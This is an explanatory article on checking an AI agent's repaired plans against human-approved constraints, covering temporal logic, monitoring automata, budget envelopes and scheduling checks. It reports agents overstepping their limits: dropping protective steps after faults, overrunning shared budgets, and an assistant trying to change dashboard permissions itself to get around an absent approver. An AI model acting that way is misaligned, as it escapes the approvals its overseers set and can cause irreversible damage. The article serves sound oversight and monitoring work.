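# Approving constraints instead of fixed plans: automated checks on the plans an AI agent repairs

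## Plans, repairs and what a human approval covers

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Many agents start by writing a plan, which is a sequence or branching set of actions. If the actions could do damage, a person may read the plan and approve it. But a plan relies on a prediction of how the work will go, and the prediction is often wrong. The agent then changes the plan and is no longer following the one the person approved.

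One response is to have the person approve constraints instead of a fixed list of steps. The constraints might require one action to come before another, cap the money the agent can spend, or describe what the finished job looks like. A program called a checker then tests every changed plan against these constraints. It is hard to decide how much to rely on a passed check, and in particular whether it can replace human review of the new plan.

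### Why plans break

*Plan Repair* (van der Krogt and de Weerdt, 2004) uses a trip from the Netherlands to Edinburgh to show why plans need repair. The plan is to book a flight, walk to the station, buy a train ticket and travel to Schiphol Airport. An action can fail, as when a long queue at the ticket counter makes the traveller miss the train. The world can differ from what the planner assumed, as when construction works have stopped the early trains. The goal can also change, as when the traveller learns that the meeting is at a particular address and "Edinburgh" is no longer precise enough.

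Language-model agents run into these problems too, and their tools fail in ways that are harder to spot than a missed train. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 400 tasks on simulated tools and broke the tools on purpose. Some failures were explicit, such as a "not found" error. Others were implicit, meaning the tool returned a well-formed answer with wrong content, such as a negative stock count. Either kind could be transient, so a retry solved it, or permanent, so the agent had to find another route or stop.

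Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the nine models when nothing went wrong, completing 77% of the tasks. Its success rate fell to 49% when a tool gave an error that a retry would clear, to 27% when the tool stayed down, and to about 6% when the tool returned wrong output without an error. Warning the model of possible failures in the prompt raised its success rate with wrong output to only between 25% and 28%. Newer models may do better, although Zhu and colleagues also found that recovery improves with model size 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task performance.

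### What plan repair is

Plan repair means changing the part of a plan that the agent has not yet executed, after a failure or a surprise. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe it as alternating between removing actions that no longer work and adding actions that get the agent from its current state to its goal. According to *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014), STRIPS, a robot planning system from 1972, already came with a monitor called PLANEX that recognised failures and replanned.

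Researchers often separate repair, which keeps as much of the old plan as possible, from replanning, which starts afresh. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared the two and called the similarity between the old plan and the new one "stability". Tewari (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* that in one set of those tests, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66%. The distinction matters less for approval, because both leave the agent with a plan that nobody has approved. "Plan repair" here therefore covers both.

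Specialists disagree on what counts as a legitimate repair. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) studied three algorithms for planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, and showed that each solves a different problem. Suppose a task consists of steps 1, 2 and 3, and step 3 turns out to be impossible after the agent has done the first two. A second method for the same task has its own three steps. Two of the algorithms let the agent start the task over by the second method, with steps 1 and 2 left in the record. The other rejects this because no valid plan for the task could have produced that sequence of five actions. A repair can therefore be valid as a plan for the remaining work but not as part of the complete record. Anyone who checks repairs has to decide which of the two to check, and a rule about the order of actions only makes sense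 over the complete record.

A language-model agent's repair procedure can be much looser than any of these. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) prints the replanning prompt for an agent that works on web pages. The prompt lets the model either start over completely or continue from the last successful action, and tells it to reflect on what the user is trying to accomplish. It doesn't tell the model to stay within anything the user agreed to earlier.

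### A database migration

Take a company that has to move its customer records to a new database. The agent has four actions:

- *b*: back up the old database
- *c*: copy the records to the new database
- *v*: run the verification tool, which compares the new database with the old one
- *d*: delete the old database

The letter *v* means only that the tool ran, not that it found the two databases to match. An administrator reads and approves the plan *b, c, v, d*, with a budget of $50 and a deadline of Sunday at 22:00.

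The backup succeeds, but the copy times out partway, leaving some records missing from the new database. Tewari counts a broken action together with every later action that depends on it. By that count, the failed copy puts three of the four approved steps in doubt: the copy itself, the verification and the deletion of the old database. There is little point in verifying a partial copy as though it were complete, and deleting the old database now would be reckless.

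The agent proposes to repair the plan by running the verification tool to find out which records are missing, copying those, and then deleting the old database. The remaining plan is *v, c, d*, and the complete sequence, including the steps already taken, is *b, c, v, c, d*. The new plan looks sensible, but the administrator has never seen it.

### Three ways to treat the old approval

The agent could go back to the administrator with every repair. This is the safest option in principle, because a person decides on the actual plan, but it is slow. If the copy fails on Saturday night and the administrator is asleep until late on Sunday, the agent has to wait and may miss the deadline. An agent that runs into many small failures will also send many requests, and there is a fair amount of evidence that people approve prompts with little reading. Tewari models this kind of burden formally as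 a penalty for each action that a revision changes, since human overseers and other agents may be relying on the old plan. In the model, when replanning takes no effort, that reliance is the only reason to keep an old plan. Language models are bringing replanning closer to that point by making repairs easy to produce, but a person still needs a lot of time to read them.

Alternatively, the agent could carry on under the old approval, since the repaired plan still moves the records as the administrator wanted. This risks losing protections that were in the approved plan, because an agent working around a failure can drop them and still complete the task. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested seven language models on workflows that required a protective step before a sensitive one, such as a backup before a change to a file. In 50 of the 496 runs that hit a fault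 and still ended normally, the agent dropped or invalidated a required protection after the fault. In 39 of those 50, it still completed the requested task, so a person who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. Completing the task is therefore poor evidence that a repair kept to what the approver cared about. The experimenters caused the faults deliberately, so the 10% rate does not indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.

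The remaining option is to approve constraints and check each repair against them. The agent continues if the repair passes and goes back to a person if the repair fails. This is almost as fast as letting the old approval stand, and the check can catch a repair that would remove a protection. However, the check is only as good as the constraints, which the administrator has to write or accept before anyone knows what will go wrong.

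### One trace or a set of traces

Approving a plan and approving constraints permit different sets of traces. A trace is the sequence of actions and observed results that execution produces. When the administrator approves *b, c, v, d*, the approval permits only the trace in which those four actions happen in that order and each works as expected. A branching plan permits one trace per branch. Strictly speaking, execution left the approved trace when the copy failed, before the agent had changed anything.

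Now suppose that the administrator approves a list of constraints, C. The approval then permits every trace that satisfies all of them:

permitted set = { t : t satisfies every constraint in C }

The approved plan belongs to this set if the administrator has written the constraints sensibly, and the set usually has many other members. A repaired plan passes the check when every trace it could produce, starting from what the agent has already done, lies inside the set.

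This way of thinking comes from the theory of concurrent programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of executions, and a program has the property when all of its executions belong to the set. Planning researchers independently arrived at a similar idea. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe a common view of planning in which the planner starts with all possible sequences of actions and adds constraints ("action 5 should take place before action 14") until it has narrowed them down to a solution. On this view, a person who approves constraints stops the narrowing earlier, when the remaining differences no longer matter to them, and leaves the rest to the agent.

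A simpler check would accept any repair that stays close to the approved plan, but it could miss important changes in order if it used Fox and colleagues' measure of closeness. That measure counts the actions that appear in one plan and not in the other, and ignores their order. It gives the same score to *b, c, v, c, d* and *b, c, c, v, d*, although the administrator would care a lot about whether *v* comes before or after the second *c*.

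The other substitute is a list of permitted actions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, show why this falls short, using the example of an agent diagnosing a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software and may direct live traffic to the selected version, but if it does both, it must record a review in between. A rule that checks only the current action can't enforce this, because the request to direct traffic is the same whether or not the agent has recorded a review. In Zhu and Wang's system, the human therefore approves a set of permitted traces, together with forbidden states, resource limits, outstanding obligations and a closing condition.

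### Safety, liveness, invariants and goal conditions

A checker can do different things with different kinds of constraints. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) drew the main distinction, between safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens.

The rule "the agent never runs *d* unless it has already run *b* and *v*" is a safety property. If the agent breaks it, the violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. In Alpern and Schneider's formal definition, every execution that violates a safety property has some finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. This makes safety properties convenient to enforce, since a program can watch for the violation and may be able to step in before it happens.

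"The agent eventually deletes the old database" is a liveness property, because no finite trace can violate it. An agent that has failed to copy the data forty times might still succeed on the next attempt and then delete the old database. A constraint with a deadline, such as "the migration is complete by Sunday at 22:00", is a safety property, because anyone can see at 22:01 whether the agent has broken it.

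An invariant is a safety property that requires a condition to hold at every step of execution. Lamport's example is that the number of messages in a buffer is never less than zero or more than the buffer's capacity. In the migration, "total spending is at most $50" is an invariant.

A goal condition states, in a form that a program can test, what must be true when the task ends. For the migration, it could be that every record in the backup also exists in the new database and that the old database is gone. An approval needs something like this because safety properties alone don't require progress. An agent could make the backup and then do nothing else without breaking the rule about deletion or exceeding the budget. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which helps explain why a useful approval tends to cover both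 what must not happen along the way and where the work must end up.

### Checking the repair

Suppose the administrator had approved the rule about deletion, the budget, the deadline and the goal condition, and the agent submits *b, c, v, c, d*. Assume that the second copy fits the budget and the deadline. The repaired plan passes because the backup and the verification both come before the deletion and, if the second copy works, the new database will hold every record and the old one will be gone.

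An administrator who read it would probably question the last two steps. The verification tool runs before the second copy, so nothing checks the records moved in that copy before the agent deletes the original. Ma and colleagues describe the same pattern with files. An agent that edits a file and then backs it up has performed both required operations but saved the wrong version.

A stricter rule, such as one requiring *v* to come after the last *c* and before *d*, would catch this. It is easy to write once someone has thought of it. But the administrator was picturing *b, c, v, d* when approving the constraints, and for that plan the loose rule and the strict one have the same effect. They differ only in a repair that nobody had imagined yet. Similarly, the guarantees that Zhu and Wang prove for their system do not cover whether the person chose a desirable contract.

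A tired administrator could miss the problem too, and a checker will add up the spending more reliably than most people. So human review and the automated check have to be compared case by case, by asking what a person reading the repaired plan would catch that the check would miss.

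## Writing an approval as temporal-logic constraints

A program can check a constraint only if it is written in a language with an exact meaning. "Back up before deleting" leaves open whether the backup must come directly before the deletion, and whether one backup is enough for two deletions. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, has a different formula for each reading. Pnueli's version deals with executions that never end, so the finite-trace version, LTLf, is better suited to an agent's task, which does end. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) sets out the syntax and meaning of LTLf. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), uses it to define an agent's plan as safe when the finite trace the plan produces satisfies the formula.

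### The operators

An LTLf formula starts from propositions, which are true or false at each position of a trace. In the migration, the proposition *b* is true wherever the agent makes a backup, and *c*, *v* and *d* work the same way. Formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→), and with operators that refer to other positions. At position *i* of a trace:

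- X φ ("next") is true if there is a position *i* + 1 and φ is true there.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at *i* or somewhere later.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at *i* and everywhere later.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at *i* or somewhere later, and φ is true at every position from *i* up to just before that one.
- O φ ("once") is true if φ is true at *i* or somewhere earlier.

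A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first position. "Once" belongs to a past-time relative of LTLf, and *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes both logics. They can express exactly the same rules, but many approvals are easier to write in terms of what has already happened.

Formulas can have unexpected effects at the end of a finite trace. The formula G(*b* → X *c*) requires a copy directly after every backup, so it rejects any trace that ends with a backup. An administrator who wants the agent to keep verifying might write G F *v*, "always, eventually verify". On an infinite trace, this requires verification again and again. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it requires only that the last action be a verification. The trace *b, c, d, v* would pass, although the agent verifies only after deleting the original.

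### Common patterns

Few people are comfortable writing such formulas, so *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, collects the most common requirements as patterns. An author can pick a pattern and fill in the events. The group also studied more than 600 specifications written for verification tools and found that over 94% were instances of the patterns. Other researchers have extended the collection, according to the project's page, *Temporal Specification Patterns*.

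The table shows three of the patterns and a version of the response pattern with a step limit. It adds two actions to the migration, notifying the support team (*n*) and exporting customer records outside the company (*x*).

| Pattern | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The agent never exports records | G ¬*x* |
| Precedence | Every deletion has a backup before it | G(*d* → O *b*) |
| Response | After every deletion, the agent eventually notifies support | G(*d* → F *n*) |
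| Bounded response | After every deletion, the agent notifies support within two actions | G(*d* → (X *n* ∨ X X *n*)) |

A pattern can also apply to only part of a trace. For example, G(*d* → G ¬*c*) forbids copying after the first deletion but not before it.

### The deletion rule as an automaton

The administrator's rule was that the agent never runs *d* unless it has already run *b* and *v*. In LTLf with "once", this is two precedence constraints:

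G(*d* → O *b*) ∧ G(*d* → O *v*)

A program can check a trace against the formula by first converting the formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one step at a time. Its current state and the next input determine its next state. As *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021) explains, every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.

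In general, the automaton reads a set of true propositions at each step, so four propositions give 16 possible inputs. The migration agent performs one action at a time, so only four of these inputs can occur. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) uses the same simplification for records of business processes.

The automaton for the deletion rule has to remember whether a backup has happened and whether a verification has happened. That takes four states, and a fifth records a violation:

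| Current state | after *b* | after *c* | after *v* | after *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Backup | Neither | Verify | Violation |
| Backup | Backup | Backup | Both | Violation |
| Verify | Both | Verify | Verify | Violation |
| Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The automaton starts in "Neither" and accepts a trace that ends in any state except "Violation". On the approved plan *b, c, v, d*, the backup moves it to "Backup", the copy leaves it there, and the verification moves it to "Both". The deletion keeps it in "Both", so the automaton accepts the plan. On *b, d*, the backup moves it to "Backup" and the deletion moves it to "Violation", where it stays whatever the agent does next.

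The repaired plan *b, c, v, c, d* also ends in "Both", so it passed the check even though nothing verifies the second copy. The stricter rule needs one more operator. φ S ψ ("since") is true if ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every position after that. The formula G(*d* → (¬*c* S *v*)) requires that, at every deletion, the agent has verified and has not copied anything since. If this formula replaces the constraint on *v*, the automaton keeps its five states and changes only in the effect of *c*, which now moves it from "Both" back to "Backup" and from "Verify" back to "Neither". The repaired plan reaches "Backup" after the second copy, and the deletion takes it to "Violation".

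### Whole plans and unfinished traces

A checker that reads a whole proposed plan can return yes or no because it has every action. A monitor reads the trace while the agent is still working, so it has only the actions taken so far. After *b, c*, the agent has not broken the deletion rule, but its next action could break it.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, proposed three verdicts for this situation. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" if some satisfy it and others violate it. They also gave a procedure for building a monitor that reaches a definite verdict as early as possible. Their definition is for infinite traces, but the idea also applies to finite ones.

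For the deletion rule, the monitor can take the verdict from the automaton's state. "Violation" means false, and "Neither", "Backup" and "Verify" mean not yet decided. "Both" means true, even if the agent has not deleted anything, because no later action can break the rule. So after one backup and one verification, the loose rule no longer constrains the migration. The agent could make ten more faulty copies of the records, and every repair would still pass. Under the stricter rule, the verdict never becomes permanently true, because any further copy requires another verification.

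"Not yet decided" covers two situations. After *b*, the deletion rule holds so far, but the agent could still break it. After a deletion without a notification, the response rule G(*d* → F *n*) doesn't hold yet, but the agent could still satisfy it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) distinguishes them by using four verdicts. When the session ends, any outstanding obligation becomes a violation. A monitor that only raises an alarm on "false" would therefore miss every unfinished obligation unless it ran one more check at the end.

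### What remains permitted

The residual connects a repair, which covers only the remaining actions, to the approval, which covers the complete trace. If the agent has already produced the trace *u*, the residual is the set of continuations that would keep the complete trace inside the permitted set:

residual after *u* = { *w* : *u* followed by *w* is in the permitted set }

Each state of the automaton corresponds to one residual. In "Backup", the residual contains every continuation in which a verification comes before any deletion. In "Both" it contains every continuation, and in "Violation" it contains none.

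When the copy failed during the migration, the agent had done *b* and *c*, so the automaton was in "Backup". The repair *v, c, d* is in the residual, but a repair that went straight to *d* would not be. The checker doesn't have to reread the earlier actions, because the state records everything about them that matters to the rule.

A program can also compute the residual by rewriting the formula, without building the automaton. The backup half of the deletion rule has an equivalent form without past operators:

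(¬*d* U *b*) ∨ G ¬*d*

In words, either the agent doesn't delete until it has made a backup, or it never deletes. If the next action is *c*, the formula stays as it is. If it is *b*, the backup, the formula becomes "true" and the constraint is finished, and if it is *d*, the deletion, the formula becomes "false". Xiao and colleagues update the formula this way, which keeps the work for each new action from growing with the length of the trace.

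### The cost of translation

According to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, a deterministic automaton translated from an LTLf formula can have a number of states doubly exponential in the formula's size. Ignoring constants, a formula of size 5 could need 2^(2^5) states, or about 4.3 billion.

A formula that uses only past operators needs at most a singly exponential number of automaton states, which for size 5 would be 32. The deletion rule can be written this way: at the end of the trace, every deletion had a backup and a verification before it. De Giacomo et al. (2020) caution in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that this smaller bound helps only with rules written in past form from the start, because converting an existing formula itself takes a lot of computation.

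These are worst cases, and *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the automata as often quite small in practice. An approval made of many simple rules can also avoid a large automaton by using a separate one for each rule. If a deletion had ten prerequisites instead of two, a single automaton would need 2^10 + 1 = 1,025 states to track which of them had happened. Ten separate automata with three states each would catch the same violations.

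Separate automata can, however, fail to detect immediately that the rules can no longer all be satisfied. Suppose one rule requires a notification after every deletion and another forbids notifications once an audit has begun. If the agent deletes the database during the audit, it can still satisfy either rule, but not both. A monitor for the combined formula could report the problem at the deletion, while separate monitors would report it only when the agent sent the notification or ended the session without sending it.

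### Tool calls carry data

The letters *b* and *d* don't specify which database the agent backs up or deletes. An agent could back up the invoice database, verify it and then delete the customer database, and the resulting sequence *b, v, d* would still satisfy the rule. The letters also omit each action's result, so a failed backup still moves the automaton to "Backup".

With two databases, the administrator could write separate propositions and a separate rule for each. This doesn't work for a customer-service agent that may handle any of a million reservations, including some that don't exist yet when a person approves the rules. The rule must let the agent cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up that reservation. Other rules must compare values, for example to check that a refund equals the amount an earlier lookup returned. Propositional LTLf has no variables, so it can't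 express that two calls concern the same thing.

First-order logic adds variables and the phrases "for every" and "there exists". The backup rule becomes "for every time *t* and database *x*, if the agent deletes *x* at *t*, there exists an earlier time at which it backed up *x*."

### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C on this idea. Its rules use a small set of templates, such as *Before* and *After*, with conditions that relate one call to another. The backup rule would be:

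Before(delete(db = x), True, backup(db = y), x == y)

The "True" means the rule applies to every deletion. Conditions can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the current state of the tools. One retail rule allows the agent to read an order's details only if an earlier lookup identified a user and that user owns the order. Another requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. The record of past calls might not contain the original payment method, so Agent-C gets it through a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' state in the meantime.

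Agent-C acts while the language model is choosing a tool call. It adds the proposed call to the trace, translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, and runs Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver determines whether any values can make a formula true, where the values can be numbers or text, for example. Here it checks whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules, which is the same as checking whether the residual is non-empty. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another, up to a limit.

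Checking only that some continuation satisfies the rules gives a weak guarantee for rules about the future. If every opened file must later be closed, Agent-C will let the agent open a file because a closing call is logically possible, even if the closing tool is broken. But requiring every continuation to satisfy the rules would be far too strict, since an agent can nearly always do something wrong later.

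Kamath and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service conversations (115 retail and 50 airline), with three trials of each. They counted a task as completed only if the agent also followed the written policy. With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in every trial. The table gives the results for three of the five models.

| Model | Setting | Followed policy, no guard | Completed, no guard | Completed, Agent-C |
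|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The perfect compliance is roughly as expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never issues a call that breaks the rules it is given. It also indicates that their hand-written rules captured the policies well enough for these tasks. The completion figures are more informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, Agent-C removed violations from 30% of the runs but raised completion by only 1.5 percentage points, which suggests most blocked violations turned into unfinished tasks. Completion rose much more for the weaker Qwen model.

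Agent-C also helped against users who tried to get the agent to break the policy. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the 17 retail attacks. With it, the rate was zero for every model. The checking slowed the agent, though. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

These checks apply to single calls just before they run, but a repaired plan contains calls whose results aren't known yet. If the plan is to look up a price and then refund that amount, a checker can confirm that the lookup comes first, but it can't compare the two amounts until the lookup has returned. Agent-C's language therefore rules out any reference to results that don't exist yet. When an approval depends on such data, a check of the plan has to leave part of the answer undecided, and a monitor has to check the rest during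 execution.

### Contracts with assumptions and guarantees

Xiao and colleagues keep the temporal logic propositional by testing the data first. Their system, ContrAgent, runs a fixed set of tests on each call, including whether the agent called a given tool, whether an amount is below a limit, and whether an account number matches one the system stored earlier. Each test yields true or false, and the LTLf formula uses only those results. If a contract requires approval before a refund and caps refunds at $42, ContrAgent blocks an approved $50 refund before the tool runs because the amount fails the numeric test.

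This makes checking fast, at about 0.1 milliseconds for a typical call in one of the benchmarks, but some rules need more complex tests. The formula can't refer to "whichever reservation this call names", so a rule that requires each cancellation to follow a lookup of the same reservation needs a test that searches the stored history. Agent-C can state that relation directly.

ContrAgent also splits each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. In the migration, the assumption could be that nobody else writes to the old database, and the guarantee could be the deletion rule. If another program then changes the old database, the system reports a failed assumption and does not count the outcome against the agent. This is useful for repairs because whoever approved the constraints under that assumption probably wants to know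 it no longer holds.

Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with two other ways of enforcing a written procedure, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on seven customer-service domains. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
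| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% under the prompted procedure but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent, though ContrAgent's success rate dropped to 68%. Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of, so an independent replication would be valuable.

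Results were less favourable in a replay of recorded runs from 23 models. The contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. This rose to only 75.4% when the checker had perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to requirements that the contracts didn't cover. For 19 of the models, the checker raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs. An alarm is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a pass only cuts the odds that a run is unsafe to about a quarter of their previous value.

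## Resource and permission limits as part of the approval

The deletion rule covers only the order of backups, verifications and deletions, so the migration agent could follow it and still copy the records a hundred times on rented machines or email them to a stranger. An approval therefore also needs an envelope, which is a set of limits on the agent's resources and permissions. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that had no such limits. Two of its four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out when a $47,000 bill arrived.

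### What goes into an envelope

Ye and Tan's contracts limit the tokens (fragments of text) that a language model processes, the number of calls and searches, compute time, money and total duration. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds limits that track harm more directly, such as the number of irreversible actions and the sensitivity of the data. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) labels each budget with its purpose, its recipients, the kind of action it covers and its expiry time. It also keeps the units separate, so an agent can't use leftover money to justify disclosing more data.

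An envelope for the migration could look like this:

| Limit | Migration | How to combine the demands of several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $50 | Add them |
| Compute | Four rented machines at a time | Find the most in use at once |
| Time | Finished by Sunday at 22:00 | Take the latest finish |
| Tools | Back up, copy, verify, delete | Collect all the tools |
| Data | The old and new customer databases | Collect all the data |
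| Recipients | Nobody outside the company | Collect all the recipients |
| Expiry | Midnight on Sunday | Take the time of the last action |

The deadline is when the copying must be finished, and the expiry is when the agent's permissions end. An agent that is still copying at 22:01 has missed the deadline, but it keeps its permissions until midnight and can use them to clean up.

### Adding up a repaired plan

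Envelope E′ is no wider than E, written E′ ⊑ E, if E permits everything that E′ permits. The spending limit in E′ must be less than or equal to the one in E, and the tools, data and recipients that E′ allows must be subsets of those that E allows. Some envelopes can't be ranked, because the comparison has to hold for every limit. For example, an envelope with a $20 limit and an export tool is neither narrower nor wider than one with a $50 limit and no export tool.

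The right-hand column of the table is the aggregation rule, written ⊕, which turns the demands of single steps into a total. If the steps demand d₁, d₂, ..., dₙ, the plan passes when

d₁ ⊕ d₂ ⊕ ... ⊕ dₙ ⊑ E

The steps counted toward the limit include those the agent has already taken, because the failed copy also cost money. Suppose the backup (*b*) cost $5, each copy (*c*) costs at most $15, each verification (*v*) costs at most $2 and deletion (*d*) is free. The repaired migration *b, c, v, c, d* then costs at most $37, which is within the $50 limit.

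Checking each part of a plan separately can miss a budget overrun. Suppose the agent had split the copying between two subagents before spending anything, and each asked for $30. Each request would pass alone, but together they need $60, which is $10 over the limit. The formal rules of Zhu and Wang's system for authorizing subgoals, described earlier, require a combined total. However, the reference implementation treats resources as named items and tests only whether one set contains another, so it couldn't detect the overrun.

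Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, observed the same failure in a team of language-model agents. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 command runs on a task from the TeamBench benchmark. They exceeded it in all five trials, and in four out of five when they could see the live count. The overruns stopped only when the surrounding software kept the count and blocked any command after the 20th. Five trials per condition is very few, but the last result hardly depends on sample size because the software enforced the limit.

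The agents can also divide the budget in advance instead of keeping a shared count. If each agent's own spending plus the budgets it hands out never exceed the budget it received, total spending can't exceed the original limit. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by induction, starting from the agents that delegate nothing. The proof covers retrying, replanning, skipping a step and aborting, because all of them draw on the same pool. The limit the approver set therefore holds even for repairs that nobody foresaw.

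Mistakes in the software can still break the bound. *Concordat* (2026) describes a framework in which handing over work moves an allowance from the parent agent to the child. An early version accepted negative allowances, so a parent could increase its own budget by handing work to a child. Ye and Tan report no violations of the division rule in 50 trials, but in one of these trials an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. This happened because a monitor gets the token count for a model call only after the call has finished.

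### Resources that come back

Money is used up, while machines, disk space and database locks are held and then released, so the table lists total dollars but the peak number of machines in use. If each copy needs three machines, two copies need three when they run one after the other and six when they run together. A repair can therefore exceed the limit of four machines just by changing when its steps run.

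After a timeout, it can be unclear whether the agent has spent the money. Zhu and Wang describe a budget for two payments, divided between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment but gets no reply, so the controller treats it as failed and returns the allowance, which B then spends. A's payment then goes through, and the workers have made three payments under an approval for two. Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the controller can't distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late.

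Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is an authenticated receipt, or proof that the payment didn't happen and no longer can. If neither arrives, the money stays reserved permanently. This can waste part of a budget, but it is the right default for repairs, which often follow timeouts. In the migration, the first copy timed out, so the checker should count its full $15 even if no bill has arrived.

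### Deadlines and controllability

A simple temporal network represents the timing of a plan as a set of time points, such as the start and end of a copy, with limits on the gaps between them. Bhargava and Williams (2019), in *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks*, explain how a program can test whether any schedule meets all the limits. The program represents the limits as numbered arrows between the points and looks for a loop whose numbers add up to less than zero. If it finds one, no schedule works.

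Suppose the agent starts the second copy at 18:00 on Sunday, four hours before the deadline, and verifies it afterwards. If the copy takes at least 3.5 hours and the verification takes one hour, the loop adds up to 4 − 3.5 − 1 = −0.5 hours. The plan is half an hour short, so no schedule can meet the deadline.

But the agent doesn't choose how long a copy takes. It starts the copy and then observes when it ends, which *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (2012) calls a contingent link. If the copy could take anywhere from 1 to 3.5 hours, the test above would pass the plan because a one-hour copy leaves plenty of time, but the agent would miss the deadline if the copy were slow.

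The checker should test for controllability instead, meaning that the agent can keep every limit whatever the durations turn out to be, within stated bounds. Bhargava and Williams define three versions:

- **Strong controllability:** one fixed timetable works for all possible durations.
- **Dynamic controllability:** the agent can keep the limits by choosing times as it goes, knowing only how long the finished actions took.
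- **Weak controllability:** some timetable works for each combination of durations, but the agent may have to know the durations in advance.

If the agent must notify the support team within ten minutes after the copy ends, no fixed timetable works, but the plan is dynamically controllable because the agent can wait for the copy to finish and then send the notice. If the notice must go out half an hour before the copy ends, the plan is only weakly controllable because the agent would have to know the copy's duration in advance.

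Dynamic controllability fits the way agents work, and a program can check it in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of time points. Either-or timing rules are much harder to check. Even deciding whether any schedule satisfies them is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases.

*Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) uses the dynamic check to certify that a factory will meet every hard deadline as long as each task stays within its duration bounds. A factory can estimate these bounds by measuring its machines over many runs, but an agent calling an unfamiliar web service may have little basis for an upper bound. If the call takes longer than the assumed bound, the certificate no longer guarantees that the deadlines will be met.

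### Permissions for one task

An allowlist is a fixed list of the things an agent may do. It has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it allows more than any single task requires. A task-scoped grant covers only the current task.

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product leader Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself, in effect repairing its plan to get around an absent approver. Vuppala recommends a grant that names the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and a single action, filing one request for viewing access. The grant expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard or level of access needs new confirmation.

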